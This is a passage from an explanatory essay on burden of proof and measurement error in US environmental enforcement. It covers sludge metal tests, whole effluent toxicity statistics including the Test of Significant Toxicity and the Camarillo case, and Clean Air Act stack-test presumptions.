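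Salisbury called the results "atypical", which suggests a looser version of the same argument, that a result is doubtful because it is unusual. A high reading could be unusual because the laboratory made a mistake, or because a factory had released a lot of copper into the sewers that week. Unless one of these causes is much more common than the other, an unusual reading does little to show which occurred. The label also hurts the city because it had evidently noticed that the results were odd when it reported them, and should have started asking why then.

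### Four steps the city could have taken

The Board accepted that a city could investigate a suspect result by checking the laboratory's records, having the sample reanalysed, testing a split sample, or taking a new sample. These steps catch different mistakes, and each remains possible for a different length of time.

Laboratory records can reveal an error even after the sample is gone. Laboratories report metals in sludge by dry weight, so they have to correct for the water in it. Suppose a kilogram of wet sludge contains 200 grams of solids and 200 milligrams of copper. The correct figure is 1,000 milligrams per kilogram of dry sludge. If a technician records the solids as 100 grams, the figure doubles to 2,000, and sludge that meets a limit of 1,500 appears to exceed it. Anyone who compared the worksheet with the record of the original weighing would find the mistake. But this works only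 if the laboratory made and kept those records, and even then they may not reveal a contaminated chemical.

A laboratory can reanalyze a sample only while it still has some of the original. Metals keep better than many other pollutants, so a later test can still be informative. But a second test that uses the same contaminated reagent will repeat the error, as Allegheny Ludlum's own laboratory did for months.

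A split sample avoids that problem because another laboratory tests the other half. The city has to split the sample when it takes it, before it knows anything is wrong. Testing both halves of every sample would double the cost, but a city could store the second half and pay for an analysis only when the first result looked strange.

The last step, resampling, is more useful for sludge than for wastewater. A new bottle from a factory's outfall contains different water from the bottle that failed. Sludge in a storage pile stays where it is, so a new sample can come from the same batch. The new sample may still give a different reading because metals are not spread evenly through the pile, so the city may need several samples to get a fair average.

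By the time the EPA sued, Salisbury could take none of these steps. The sludge was already on the fields, so the city could not resample a pile, and it was too late to split a sample. The city could have checked the records or the original material only if someone had secured them while they still existed.

Testing the fields would probably not have helped the city. If a farmer spreads ten tonnes of dry sludge on a hectare and ploughs it into the top 15 centimetres, it mixes with about 2,000 tonnes of soil. Sludge with 1,600 milligrams of copper per kilogram, which breaks a limit of 1,500, raises the soil's copper by about 8 milligrams per kilogram. Sludge with 1,400 milligrams, which is within the limit, raises it by about 7. The copper already in the soil can easily vary by more than that 1-milligram difference from one part of a field to another.

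The Board did not rule out circumstantial evidence, but that evidence would have to make laboratory error a better explanation than a real rise in metals. Low readings before and after the failure would help only a little. Proof that the same laboratory had also reported too much copper in samples of known copper content would be more persuasive, especially if the errors occurred in the same week. The city could add records from nearby factories showing no unusual discharge into the sewers. Together, these might create serious doubt about the result, even with no sludge left to test.

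A city has the strongest case for relying on circumstantial evidence when it is not to blame for the lack of better evidence. If a city asked for a sample to be reanalysed and a fire at the laboratory destroyed the sample the next day, the city would have a good claim to rely on whatever evidence survived. It is harder to sympathise with a city that noticed a strange result but waited for a lawsuit before asking for a reanalysis.

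### Who could have checked

The Board also relied on the city's access to evidence. The city controlled the sludge and had chosen the laboratory, so it could find out what had gone wrong more easily than the EPA could. It also learned the results first. Larger treatment works generally report on their sludge to the EPA once a year, so a farmer may have ploughed in a suspect batch months before the agency reads about it.

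A judge who assigns the burden of proof based on access to evidence should ask who could have obtained the evidence when the test failed. By the time of a hearing, perhaps neither side can get it. If the judge considered only access at the hearing, the city's delay would make its access look no better than the agency's.

The EPA can also cause delay. Federal law generally gives the government five years to seek a civil penalty, and a city may not realise it must defend a result until a complaint arrives. Salisbury's objection is weaker because the city had called its own figures atypical, which gave it a reason to investigate whether or not anyone sued.

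The same Board had reasoned similarly in *New Waterbury, Ltd.* (1994), a case under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which regulates industrial chemicals. The company said it could not afford the penalty. The EPA has to persuade the judge that a penalty is appropriate, just as it has to prove the violation, and the Act makes ability to pay a factor in that decision. But the company has the best information about its finances.

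The Board allowed the judge to presume that a company can pay until the company raises the issue. The agency must then offer some evidence that it considered the company's ability to pay, and general information such as sales figures can be enough. Next, the company must produce specific evidence that it cannot afford the penalty despite those figures. If it does, the agency must rebut or discredit that evidence, because the agency still has the burden of persuading the judge that the penalty is appropriate.

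A city disputing its laboratory results is in much the same position as New Waterbury, with logs and samples in place of financial accounts. The main difference is that a company can probably still produce its accounts at the hearing after ignoring the question of money for two years, while a city that waits that long to investigate a strange metal reading may have nothing left to test.

### Spreading the sludge before the results arrive

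A treatment works keeps producing sludge while the city waits for laboratory results. The city can store the sludge or spread it on fields. The Board remarked that a city that spreads sludge before the results arrive does so at its own risk.

That is easy to accept when the result is correct, because the city has put too much metal on a field and cannot take it back. It is less obviously fair after a false failure, when the city has spread clean sludge and has to pay for it anyway. But the city chose to give up its best chance of showing that the sludge was clean, which was to wait and take more samples from the pile before deciding what to do with it.

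A city that waits for test results before spreading its sludge needs somewhere to store it, and farmers want it at particular times of year. The penalty in this case gave cities little financial reason to wait. If one load in 50 fails and each failure costs $590, spreading without waiting costs an average of about $12 per load in penalties. Storage could easily cost more. The EPA can seek larger penalties, and a city may care about its reputation or its relations with farmers, but the threat of losing a case like Salisbury's would not by itself persuade many cities to build a storage shed.

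### Excuses for a real violation

A good explanation for an accurate high result does not usually excuse a city or company. Any failure to comply with a discharge permit violates the Clean Water Act and can lead to enforcement or the loss of the permit, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions applicable to all permits*. The upset defence, which Union Oil tried to use, is an exception. The noncompliance must be unintentional and temporary, according to EPA's *Standard Conditions of NPDES Permits* (2015), a set of training slides on the national permit programme.

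Unlike a claim of laboratory error, an upset is an affirmative defence, so the permit holder must prove it. Alaska's version of the rule, *Upset; terms and conditions* in the Alaska Administrative Code, requires the permit holder to show that an upset occurred, what caused it, that the plant was being properly operated at the time, and that the permit holder notified the regulator within 24 hours. The evidence can be signed operating logs from the time of the incident or other relevant evidence.

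The defence does not cover poor management. A parallel federal rule for factories that discharge into city sewers, reproduced by FindLaw, excludes noncompliance caused by operational error, inadequate treatment facilities, lack of preventive maintenance or careless operation. A metal-plating plant might qualify if its treatment tanks failed in an extraordinary flood, but not if they failed because nobody had repaired a pump.

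The 24-hour notice protects the regulator from suing before it learns about the flood. The hearing rules set no such deadline for claiming laboratory error, and setting one would be hard because a company may not discover a contaminated reagent for months. The need to produce specific evidence gives the regulator some of the same protection, since a company that raises the error later will struggle to prove it if it has not kept the samples and records.

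Alaska limits the upset defence to "technology-based" limits, which regulators set according to what treatment equipment can achieve. Good equipment occasionally fails in exceptional conditions, so it makes some sense to allow for those failures. Limits on metals in sludge, however, are meant to protect people and the environment, so this kind of defence would probably not have helped Salisbury even if a flood had caused its high readings.

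The upset defence may also depend on what the permit says. In *Union Oil*, according to the opinion on Justia, the company argued that the law required its permit to include the defence. The Sierra Club replied that the company should have objected when the regulator issued the permit. A company does not need a permit clause to claim laboratory error.

A plant can argue both that the laboratory's zinc figure was wrong and that, if the figure was right, a flood was to blame. The judge has to take these arguments in order. If the evidence leaves a 50% chance that the zinc exceeded the limit, the EPA has not proved a violation and the flood does not matter. If the EPA persuades the judge that there is a 70% chance of an exceedance, the plant then has to prove the upset. It loses if it can show only a 50% chance that the flood would excuse the exceedance.

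The plant is liable even though the chance that it exceeded the limit without an excuse is only 35% (70% of 50%). If the EPA had to prove both the exceedance and the lack of an excuse, the plant would win on the same evidence. The plant loses because the flood is treated as an affirmative defence, which makes the plant bear the uncertainty about its own excuse.

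## Toxicity tests with a known rate of false failures

A laboratory can follow every instruction and still fail harmless wastewater by chance. A plant that wants to argue this happened needs to know how often the test fails harmless samples, and for many tests nobody has that figure. The EPA has set and measured this rate for one family of tests under the Clean Water Act.

These tests measure *whole effluent toxicity*, the combined effect of everything in a plant's discharged wastewater (effluent) on living organisms. A metal-plating plant can meet its separate limits for zinc, copper and nickel and still release a mixture that kills fish, or a chemical that no regulator has yet recognised as toxic. The EPA therefore makes some permit holders test their wastewater on fish, water fleas or algae.

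### Seven days with water fleas

One of the tests uses *Ceriodaphnia dubia*, a water flea. Under EPA's *Method 1002.0* (2002), the laboratory takes water fleas less than 24 hours old and puts some in clean control water and the rest in effluent, usually at five or more concentrations. It keeps them for about a week, long enough for three broods, and counts how many survive and how many young they have.

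The most important concentration is the one the permit specifies for the river after mixing. If effluent makes up 40% of the water below the outfall, the water fleas in 40% effluent need to do about as well as the control fleas. The test counts only if at least 80% of the control fleas survive and the surviving females average at least 15 young.

Water fleas do not all have the same number of young, so the two groups will differ a little even if the effluent is harmless. The laboratory uses a statistical test to decide whether the difference is larger than chance would easily produce. The highest concentration with no statistically significant effect is the *no observed effect concentration*. If that concentration is lower than the effluent's concentration in the river, the sample fails. The EPA also approves a measure that estimates the concentration that would reduce growth or reproduction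 by 25%.

### The industry's case against the method

The EPA first approved these methods in 1995. Dischargers sued, the agency agreed in a settlement to make changes, and it issued the revised methods in *Guidelines Establishing Test Procedures for the Analysis of Pollutants* (2002). The Edison Electric Institute and other groups representing companies and cities then sued again over four of the ten methods, all of which measure chronic toxicity, which includes harm such as stunted growth or fewer offspring. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the challenge in *Edison Electric Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), in an opinion by Judge Randolph.

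The industry's main complaint was that the EPA had not held the toxicity tests to its usual scientific criteria, which include accuracy. A chemist can check a zinc test by dissolving a known amount of zinc in pure water and comparing the result with that amount. This check doesn't work for toxicity because the test itself defines toxicity. The EPA calls such a property a "method-defined analyte". The court accepted that the agency could not measure the tests' bias (persistent error in one direction) because there was no independent true value to compare the results with. That left precision, or how closely repeated tests of the same sample agree.

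The EPA and the industry drew opposite conclusions about the toxicity test's precision from essentially the same data. Precision is usually measured by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation (the typical spread of the results) divided by their average. On one set of data, the EPA's approach gave 0.43 and the industry's gave 1.47. Approved chemical tests for organic compounds ranged from 0.12 to 1.04, so the EPA's figure was within the range for those tests and the industry's was well above it.

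The difference came from the scale. The EPA used the percentage of effluent at which the effect disappeared, while the industry used "toxicity units", which are 100 divided by that percentage. Toxicity units stretch the differences between the most toxic results. Going from 100% to 50% adds one unit, but going from 12.5% to 6.25% adds eight. The court called the industry's choice an error. The choice of scale doesn't affect whether a sample passes, since a limit of 4 units is the same as a limit of 25%, but toxicity units make the method look more erratic.

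### Two meanings of a false positive

The industry also claimed that between 12.5% and 56% of results were false positives. The EPA calculated an overall rate of 1.3%, with no method above 5%.

The agency's figures came from EPA (2001), a study in which many laboratories tested samples without knowing which contained a toxic substance and which were clean "blanks". More than 90% of the laboratories completed the tests under the required procedures. The EPA counted a false positive when a laboratory found toxicity in a blank, whereas the industry counted any result that showed more toxicity than the median for that sample. By the industry's definition, even a very precise method produces false positives, because some results always come out above the median.

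The industry's definition was poor, but the underlying problem was real. Permits may allow some toxicity. Randolph gave the example of a plant with a limit of 3 toxicity units whose effluent usually tests at 2 but sometimes at 4, which would be a violation. The court classed this as a problem of precision and said that errors will also let some plants pass when they should fail.

That is a fair defence of the method, since every measurement varies and the court had to decide whether this one varied too much. But it doesn't help the plant that usually tests at 2, which gains nothing when a dirtier plant tests low by chance. A result of 4 would be a false failure for this plant, and the EPA's 1.3% doesn't measure how often that happens because it covers only samples with no toxicity.

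Dischargers had also commissioned their own study of clean samples. Moore (2004), in *Interlaboratory Evaluation of Chronic WET Test Precision Using Non-Toxic Matrix Blank Samples*, reported on 17 identical split samples that 14 laboratories had tested on water fleas. The samples were non-toxic but contained the natural mix of dissolved salts found in rivers in the western United States. This was sensible because a plant in Arizona needs to know how often water like its own fails. The court was satisfied by EPA studies linking the tests to harm in streams, including some in the West, and thought it unrealistic to demand a study of every stream in the country.

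Even a low rate of false failures adds up over repeated tests. If a plant's effluent is harmless and each monthly test has a 5% chance of failing it, the plant has a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year. With a 1.3% rate, the chance is about 15%.

### What a permit holder can still argue

The court distinguished between the validity of a method and the validity of one result. The Clean Water Act does not let a defendant in a penalty case attack a testing rule that it could have challenged when the EPA issued it, so this lawsuit was the industry's chance to attack the method. But the opinion did not "foreclose a defense that the result is wrong". Randolph noted that even by the EPA's calculations the tests would sometimes be wrong, and that the agency had warned against seeking a civil penalty based on a single test.

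The industry's lawyers had argued that a failed test would create an irrebuttable presumption of guilt, which would violate due process. The court's distinction answers most of that argument, since the plant can still contest the result. The court did not say what evidence the plant would need or who would have to persuade the judge. In the Ninth Circuit's states, a plant that had reported the failure itself would also have to overcome *Union Oil*.

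Municipal dischargers still found something to like in the decision. NACWA, a trade association for city wastewater agencies, told its members in the subject line of *Legal Alert 04-11* (2004) that the court had offered permit holders "helpful guidance".

A plant that blames chance for a failed test may have trouble using this defence, because a judge cannot tell from the method's general error rate which failures are false. Results at other concentrations in the same test may help. If water fleas in 40% effluent had fewer young than the controls, while those in 80% effluent did as well as the controls, chance is a better explanation than poison. A prompt second test would also help.

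### Starting from harmless or starting from toxic

The older test starts from the *null hypothesis* that the effluent is harmless. A null hypothesis is the assumption that stands in a statistical test unless there is strong enough evidence against it. If the evidence is weak because the fleas' litters varied a lot, the assumption stands and the sample passes. The regulator therefore bears the risk of an inconclusive test.

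The EPA's *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System Test of Significant Toxicity Implementation Document* (2010) offered regulators a way to reverse the burden of proof. The Test of Significant Toxicity starts from the null hypothesis that the effluent is toxic, and the sample fails unless the data show otherwise. The EPA took the idea from drug regulation, where similar statistics can show that two medicines have nearly the same effect.

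The test also needs a definition of "toxic". For chronic tests the EPA set a fraction, b, at 0.75, so effluent is unacceptably toxic if organisms exposed to it do no more than 75% as well as the controls. The laboratory then calculates

t = (effluent mean − b × control mean) / √(s_e²/n_e + b² s_c²/n_c)

where s is the standard deviation, n is the number of replicates (separate test chambers), and the letters e and c stand for effluent and control. The top of the fraction is how far the effluent group beat the 75% mark. The bottom is the uncertainty in that figure, which grows when the results vary and shrinks with more replicates. The sample passes if t is above a critical value.

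The simplest version of the older test divides the difference between the control mean and the effluent mean by its uncertainty, and fails the sample if the result exceeds a critical value. Laboratories that compare several concentrations at once use more elaborate versions, such as Dunnett's test.

Suppose the control fleas average 20 young and the fleas in effluent average 17, a 15% reduction, with ten replicates in each group. The critical value is about 1.73 for the older test, at its usual 5% error rate, and about 0.86 for the newer test, at the 20% rate the EPA chose for this species.

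| Standard deviation in both groups | Older test | Newer test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | t = 2.24, fail | t = 1.69, pass |
| 7 | t = 0.96, pass | t = 0.72, fail |

The plant and the averages are the same in both rows. With consistent results, the older test fails the sample because the 15% reduction is clearly real, while the newer test passes it because the reduction is clearly smaller than 25%. With erratic results, neither point is clear, so the older test passes the sample and the newer one fails it.

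The choice of null hypothesis corresponds to the burden of persuasion in a trial, since it determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. The critical value acts like a standard of proof. The fraction b instead changes what counts as a violation.

The EPA moved the burden of proof to the discharger, but at the same time it lowered the amount of proof needed and allowed some harm. The newer test is often more lenient than the older one for small effects, even though it presumes toxicity until proven otherwise.

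The tolerance is also necessary, because a plant can't prove that its effluent has no effect. A test on a finite number of fleas can always miss a tiny effect. If the EPA had reversed the null hypothesis and set b at 1, the plant would have had to prove that its wastewater was better for fleas than clean water. At the 20% error rate, harmless effluent would have passed only one time in five.

### Who gains from a careful laboratory

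The next table gives the approximate chance of failing each test in the same setup, with ten replicates and a control average of 20. It assumes that litter sizes follow a bell curve and vary equally in both groups.

| True reduction in young | Standard deviation | Chance of failing the older test | Chance of failing the newer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5% | Under 1% |
| None | 7 | 5% | 17% |
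| 10% | 3 | 42% | 5% |
| 10% | 7 | 15% | 41% |
| 25% | 3 | 97% | 80% |
| 25% | 7 | 46% | 80% |

Under the older test, a plant whose effluent reduces reproduction by 25% has a good reason to prefer a laboratory with erratic results, because they cut its chance of failing from 97% to 46%. A plant whose effluent reduces reproduction by 10% also benefits from erratic results. Only the regulator has a reason to want precise results, but the discharger usually chooses the laboratory.

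Under the newer test, a plant with a 10% reduction is better off with a careful laboratory, which cuts its chance of failing from 41% to 5%. Dirtier plants can still benefit slightly from erratic results, which raise the chance of passing from under 1% to about 6% at a true reduction of 35%.

The plant can also pay for more replicates. If the standard deviation is 7 and the averages stay at 20 and 17, it would pass the newer test with 15 replicates in each group instead of ten. Under the older test, extra replicates would eventually hurt the plant, and it would fail with 31 in each group. The EPA points out that the plant has to choose the number before the test begins. As with splitting a sample, the plant has to take this precaution before it knows whether there will be a dispute.

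The agency calls the newer test a way for a permit holder to "prove a negative". It advises regulators to use the test instead of the older one, not in addition to it. If the plant in the example had to pass both tests, it would fail whether its standard deviation was 3 or 7.

The EPA aimed to keep false failures low even though it had reversed the presumption. It wanted effluent with a reduction of 10% or less to fail no more than 5% of the time, given the precision that laboratories normally achieve. It then used data from more than 2,000 real tests and over a million simulated ones to find the lowest rate of false passes compatible with that limit. For effluent at the 25% threshold, the false-pass rate was 5% for sea urchin fertilisation, 20% for water fleas and 25% for fathead minnows. Minnow tests distinguish less reliably between the two kinds of effluent, and the EPA accepted more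 false passes, which put the river at risk, rather than more false failures.

According to the peer-review record, an earlier EPA draft fixed the rate of false passes at 5% for every method and varied b, which would have defined toxicity differently for each species. The final version uses one definition for all chronic tests and varies the strength of proof instead. This seems easier to defend to a plant that has to use a different species from its neighbour.

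The 2010 guidance also undercuts part of the reasoning in *Edison Electric*. The D.C. Circuit was reassured that the older methods gave dischargers the benefit of the doubt, because they limited false failures to 5% and false passes to 20%. Six years later, the EPA wrote that its toxicity programme did not control the rate of false passes. In the table's 46% case, for example, effluent with a 25% reduction passes the older test more than half the time.

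### California's attempt to use the newer test

California's water regulator, the State Water Resources Control Board, began work on new toxicity rules in 2003 and proposed the newer test in 2011. Many of the state's existing standards were expressed in words, and regional offices interpreted them differently. The board said in a fact sheet that the newer test would give a clear pass or fail and an incentive to produce good data. It adopted the policy in December 2020 and readopted it in October 2021 after a court order on another matter, according to its *State Policy for Water Quality Control* (2020).

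The policy wrote the presumption into the water-quality standard. The California Code of Regulations describes the state's toxicity objectives as a null hypothesis and an alternative hypothesis. Legislatures and courts usually treat the burden of proof separately from the rule that someone is accused of breaking, but under this policy a discharger that has not shown its water to be safe fails to meet the standard.

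The Camarillo Sanitary District and two associations of wastewater agencies sued, and in August 2025 the California Court of Appeal held in *Camarillo Sanitary District v. State Water Resources Control Board* that the state could not use the newer test to decide whether a discharger had complied with a federal permit. Federal rules approve two ways to define chronic toxicity, the no observed effect concentration and the 25% inhibition estimate. The EPA had recommended the newer test in guidance but had never adopted it as a formal rule.

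The state argued that it was still using the approved methods to produce the data and had changed only the statistics. The court replied in 2025 that toxicity is a method-defined analyte, so changing the statistics changes what counts as toxic. It said that on the state's argument a regulator could set the threshold at a 99% reduction and call almost any water safe. The EPA had benefited from the same concept in 2004, when it did not have to measure the tests' bias because toxicity has no independent true value.

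The court reproduced a comparison from EPA's *NPDES Test of Significant Toxicity Technical Document* (2010) covering tests in which the effluent had reduced the organisms' response by 10% to 15%. The older approach classed 98% of them as toxic, and the newer one classed none. States may use tests that protect the water more than federal law requires, but California did not defend the newer test on that ground. It would have struggled to do so, because the newer test plainly was not more protective for these samples.

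The objection is more to the 25% tolerance than to the reversed presumption. But nobody can prove the complete absence of an effect, so a regulator that reverses the presumption must also choose a tolerance. On the court's reasoning, that choice needs a federal rule. The court did say it was "likely true" that, as the EPA believed, the newer test was better at identifying toxicity and fairer to dischargers at risk of a false failure.

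The ruling left the policy in force as state law, except for its use in deciding compliance with federal permits. It conflicted with an unpublished December 2024 decision by another California appeal court. Regional regulators still had to respond quickly, and California Water Boards' *Groundwater Addendum 2* revised a draft permit because of the ruling.

The California Supreme Court agreed to review the case on 12 November 2025. According to a law firm's summary, the court will consider whether the state's use of the newer test violates the federal regulations and whether courts should defer to the EPA's and the state board's readings of those regulations (GMSR, *Camarillo Sanitary Dist. v. State Water Resources Control Bd*, 2025). The case was still on the court's list of pending civil appeals on 24 July 2026 (California Supreme Court, 2026).

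### Measurement uncertainty in a machine shop

ISO 14253-1, an international standard for inspecting manufactured parts, has a general rule for the same problem. Unless the parties agree otherwise, measurement uncertainty counts against whichever side has to prove its point. The measurement must be inside the limit by more than the uncertainty for a supplier to prove that a part conforms, and outside it by more than the uncertainty for a customer to prove that it does not.

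Suppose a steel shaft may be no thicker than 10.00 millimetres and the measurement is uncertain by 0.02 millimetres. The supplier needs a reading below 9.98 to prove that the shaft meets the limit, and the customer needs one above 10.02 to prove that it doesn't. At 10.01 neither can prove their case, so a dealer who has already bought the shaft can't prove to the supplier that it is bad or to the next customer that it is good.

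The plant has a zinc limit of 2.0 milligrams and an uncertainty of 0.4. Under the rule, a regulator who had to prove a violation would need a reading above 2.4. If the plant had to prove compliance, it would need a reading below 1.6. A reading of 2.2 would prove neither, although under *Union Oil* a plant that reported 2.2 would still be liable. The side with the burden of proof has the most to gain from a better instrument. If the regulator's laboratory reduced the uncertainty to 0.1, a reading of 2.2 would prove the violation.

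## How one failed smokestack test can count for many days

Disputes under an air permit are often about days when nobody took measurements, whereas a dispute over a zinc reading usually concerns a single water sample. A factory may burn fuel all year but have its smokestack tested on only a few days, so after a failed test the parties have to work out how long the excess pollution lasted.

The official measurement is a *stack test*. A crew, normally hired by the plant, puts a probe into the smokestack and measures a pollutant, usually in three runs. The average of the runs must be within the limit. Suppose a factory boiler's limit is 90 milligrams of dust per cubic metre of gas, and the runs give 84, 95 and 103. The average is 94, so the boiler fails, even though one run was within the limit.

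EPA said in its *Credible Evidence Revisions* (1997) that a smokestack test could cost up to $100,000 and take a week or more. It cited a 1990 report by Congress's auditors, who had found that large plants typically had a test once every five years.

A failed test is uncertain evidence of a plant's emissions during the rest of the year. Plants schedule and run the tests themselves, and EPA noted that they can fine-tune their equipment beforehand. If a boiler fails after that preparation, it may do no better on an ordinary day. But EPA's *Clean Air Act National Stack Testing Guidance* (2009) recommends testing under the normal conditions that are hardest on the pollution controls, which often means full capacity, so a boiler that fails may still comply on days when it runs at half capacity.

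### From one day to ninety

Congress addressed the untested days in 1990, when it rewrote the enforcement section of the Clean Air Act. Section 113(e)(2) (42 U.S.C. § 7413(e)(2)) creates a rebuttable presumption about how long a violation lasted.

The EPA or a state or local air pollution agency must notify the plant of the violation. The plaintiff must then make a prima facie showing that whatever caused the violation probably continued or recurred after the notice. Holes in the boiler's dust filters would be good evidence of this if the company did not order new filters for three months. A single load of unusually dirty coal would not be good evidence if the boiler had burned all of it by the end of the test.

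If the plaintiff succeeds, the court presumes a violation on the day of the notice and every day after, until the company establishes that it has achieved continuous compliance. The company can reduce the count by proving, by a preponderance of the evidence, that no violation occurred on particular days or that the violation was not continuing.

Suppose the boiler fails its test on day 1, the agency sends the notice on day 30, and the company establishes that it has complied continuously since day 120. The Act's text sets a maximum penalty of $25,000 a day.

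| Days | Number of days | Who must prove what | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The plaintiff must prove a violation, using the test | $25,000 |
| 2 to 29 | 28 | The plaintiff must prove any violation, without the presumption | $700,000 |
| 30 to 119 | 90 | The company must disprove the presumed violations | $2,250,000 |

Inflation adjustments have since raised the daily maximum above $120,000, so the maximum for the 90 presumed days is now more than $10 million. A judge can set a much lower penalty after considering the company's size, its record, its efforts to comply and the seriousness of the violation.

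The presumption gives the company the burden of persuasion for those 90 days. If the evidence about day 75 is evenly balanced, that day counts as a violation. In *Allegheny Ludlum*, by contrast, the government kept the burden of persuasion even though the defendant had reported its own exceedances. The difference is easy to defend because the company has better access to the evidence. It knows when the boiler ran, what it burned and when the new filters arrived, and it can order another test.

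Good records could save the company a lot of money. If it can prove that it replaced the filters on day 70 and that the boiler complied from then on, only days 30 to 69 remain, and the maximum penalty for the presumed period falls to $1 million. If it can also prove that the boiler was shut down for ten of those 40 days, the maximum falls to $750,000. At the maximum penalty of $25,000 a day, a $100,000 test saves the company money if it removes more than four days from the presumed period.

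A passing test may not be enough, though. The Act requires the company to establish *continuous* compliance, and a test shows only how the boiler performed during the test. A pass at full capacity, together with records showing that the repaired filters kept working, would be much stronger evidence than a pass alone.

The presumption also makes any dispute over the first test more important, because it extends that violation over later days. If the day 1 result was a false failure, there is no violation to extend. Section 113(e)(2) does not move the burden of proving that first violation to the company. But a retest cannot measure the gas from day 1, so a company that blames the crew will need the calibration records and any samples the laboratory has kept.

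### Evidence from outside the official test

The presumption does not cover the 28 days before the notice. A plaintiff who wants penalties for those days needs other evidence, which the EPA's regulations once seemed to exclude.

In *United States v. Kaiser Steel Corp.* (1984), a federal court in California considered limits on the opacity of smoke, meaning how much light it blocks. The official test, Method 9, requires a trained observer to look at the plume with the sun at a particular angle. The EPA offered expert testimony about days when nobody had done the test, but the court read the regulations as allowing only Method 9 observations as proof, so the agency could not prove violations on those days.

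Congress overruled that decision in 1990 by letting courts establish the duration of a violation with "any credible evidence", including evidence other than the official test. Industry groups later argued for a narrower reading, citing Senator Chafee's statement that the EPA could use other evidence once a formal test had established a violation. Even on that reading, the EPA could use other evidence to show that a violation found by a stack test lasted for additional days.

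The 1997 rule went further by allowing either side to use any credible evidence, even without an official test, to show whether the plant would have passed one at the time. For the boiler, the evidence could come from a continuous monitor in the stack, or from an engineer who can explain how much dust escapes when the filters have holes. The official test remains the benchmark, so the engineer has to connect the holes to the result a stack test would have given.

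The rule helps companies as well as regulators, because a company could use the continuous monitor to show that the boiler met its limit on day 75. EPA said the rule left the legal burdens unchanged, and the reduced burden under section 113(e)(2) would still apply when a plaintiff relied on this kind of evidence.

Citizen groups had already won cases this way. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Clean Air Implementation Project v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1998), a federal court in Colorado accepted opacity monitoring data as proof of violations in *Sierra Club v. Public Service Co.* (1995). EPA put the number of violations at more than 19,000, far more than occasional tests could have found. A court in Hawaii accepted a cement company's admission of noncompliance and its computer model of its dust emissions, along with an earlier EPA notice of violation.

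### Whether better evidence made the limits stricter

Industry groups objected that the 1997 rule tightened emission limits without changing the numbers. The EPA had set many limits using data from the official tests, and several commenters argued that it had expected plants to meet them only 95% of the time. A plant tested once a year would then fail about once in 20 years, but a continuous monitor would show it above its limit on about 18 days every year. At $25,000 a day, the maximum penalty would be about $450,000 a year. To avoid penalties, the plant would have to keep its emissions well below the limit, as if the EPA had lowered it.

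The agency replied that the Act defines an emission limit as one that applies "on a continuous basis". It said that more radar guns catch more speeding drivers but do not change the speed limit. It also pointed out that, under the industry's argument, a regulator could not fairly order extra tests at a plant it suspected of breaking the rules.

The speed-limit comparison works only if the EPA meant the limit to apply at every moment, which the industry disputed. A well-run boiler might sometimes exceed a limit based on a few short tests. Some older limits allowed for this by averaging emissions over a longer period or by excusing certain operating conditions. Where a limit had no such allowance, the EPA said companies should ask it to change the limit.

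Monitoring data from the EPA's Midwestern region gave the industry limited support. About 95% of the plants with sulphur dioxide monitors met their limits at least roughly 97% of the time. The remaining 3% would be 11 days a year for a plant that never shut down, but that time included startups and other periods that the rules excused. The agency asked several times for specific evidence of a well-run plant that could not comply, but nobody provided it. The closest anyone came was a one-page graph about an unnamed industrial boiler.

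In 1998 the D.C. Circuit dismissed the challenge as premature. Judge Randolph found "too many imponderables", since there were about 130 official tests and no fixed list of other credible evidence. The court said that a company could still raise the objection as a defence in an enforcement case.

This put air polluters in a better position than the dischargers in *Edison Electric*, who could later dispute only individual results. The boiler's owner can wait until someone uses monitor data against it and then argue that doing so makes its particular limit stricter. The court did not say which side would have to persuade the judge on that point.

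### Stopping a test that is going badly

A company whose boiler is failing a test has a reason to stop and try again another day. Suppose the boiler would pass only one test in three. If the company could abandon failing tests without consequences, it would have about a 70% chance of passing within three attempts. Drug makers are similarly tempted to retest when a batch fails.

No regulation in the main federal programmes directly addressed stopping a test, so EPA covered it in the 2009 guidance. If a plant stops a test because it is exceeding the limit and would have failed, EPA considers the plant in violation of the limit and wants regulators to record a failure. The plant also breaks its duty to test if it does not complete a test by the deadline. Regulators can use the readings from the unfinished test as evidence.

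The agency treats postponed tests similarly. A plant that misses its deadline generally violates the testing requirement, unless the regulator has granted an extension for an event beyond the plant's control. Even if the plant meets the deadline, regulators should look closely at whether it postponed the test to avoid a documented violation.

Under the rules for new plants, a company may use two runs instead of three if it accidentally loses a sample or if certain circumstances beyond its control interrupt a run, but only with the regulator's approval. Approval matters because losing a sample can change the result. If the crew loses the sample from the boiler's third run, the other two average 89.5 and the boiler passes.

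The guidance is also meant to prevent arguments about whether the test was typical. The company should record any special preparation, such as changing the filter bags, in its test plan. It should not suspend soot-blowing, the routine use of steam or air to clean ash from a boiler, just because the cleaning raises emissions. EPA recommends that trained officials watch the whole test where possible, because their presence reduces handling errors and the need for retests. A regulator who had proper notice but did not attend should not reject the results for that reason alone.

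A failure can have an innocent explanation, and EPA tells regulators in its guidance to review every failed test before deciding whether there was a violation. The guidance is not legally binding, but EPA still listed it on its website in 2026.

### When equipment breaks down

A company may accept that its boiler exceeded the limit but argue that a sudden breakdown excuses it. This is an affirmative defence, like the upset defence under water permits. It seldom applies directly to a failed stack test, because breakdowns do not count as representative test conditions. It is more useful against monitor data and for the untested days after a failed test.

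In the 1990s, the EPA included an emergency defence in its rules for Title V permits, the main federal air operating permits. To use it, a company had to prove that an emergency had occurred, that it had been operating the plant properly, and that it had taken all reasonable steps to limit the excess pollution. It also had to notify the regulator within two working days, according to the law firm Williams Mullen. Like Alaska's upset defence, this one covered only technology-based limits.

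Courts have since disagreed with the EPA about which defences it can allow. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2014), the D.C. Circuit rejected a defence that protected companies from financial penalties but left them liable for the violation. The Act gives courts the power to decide the appropriate penalty, so the EPA could not restrict that power.

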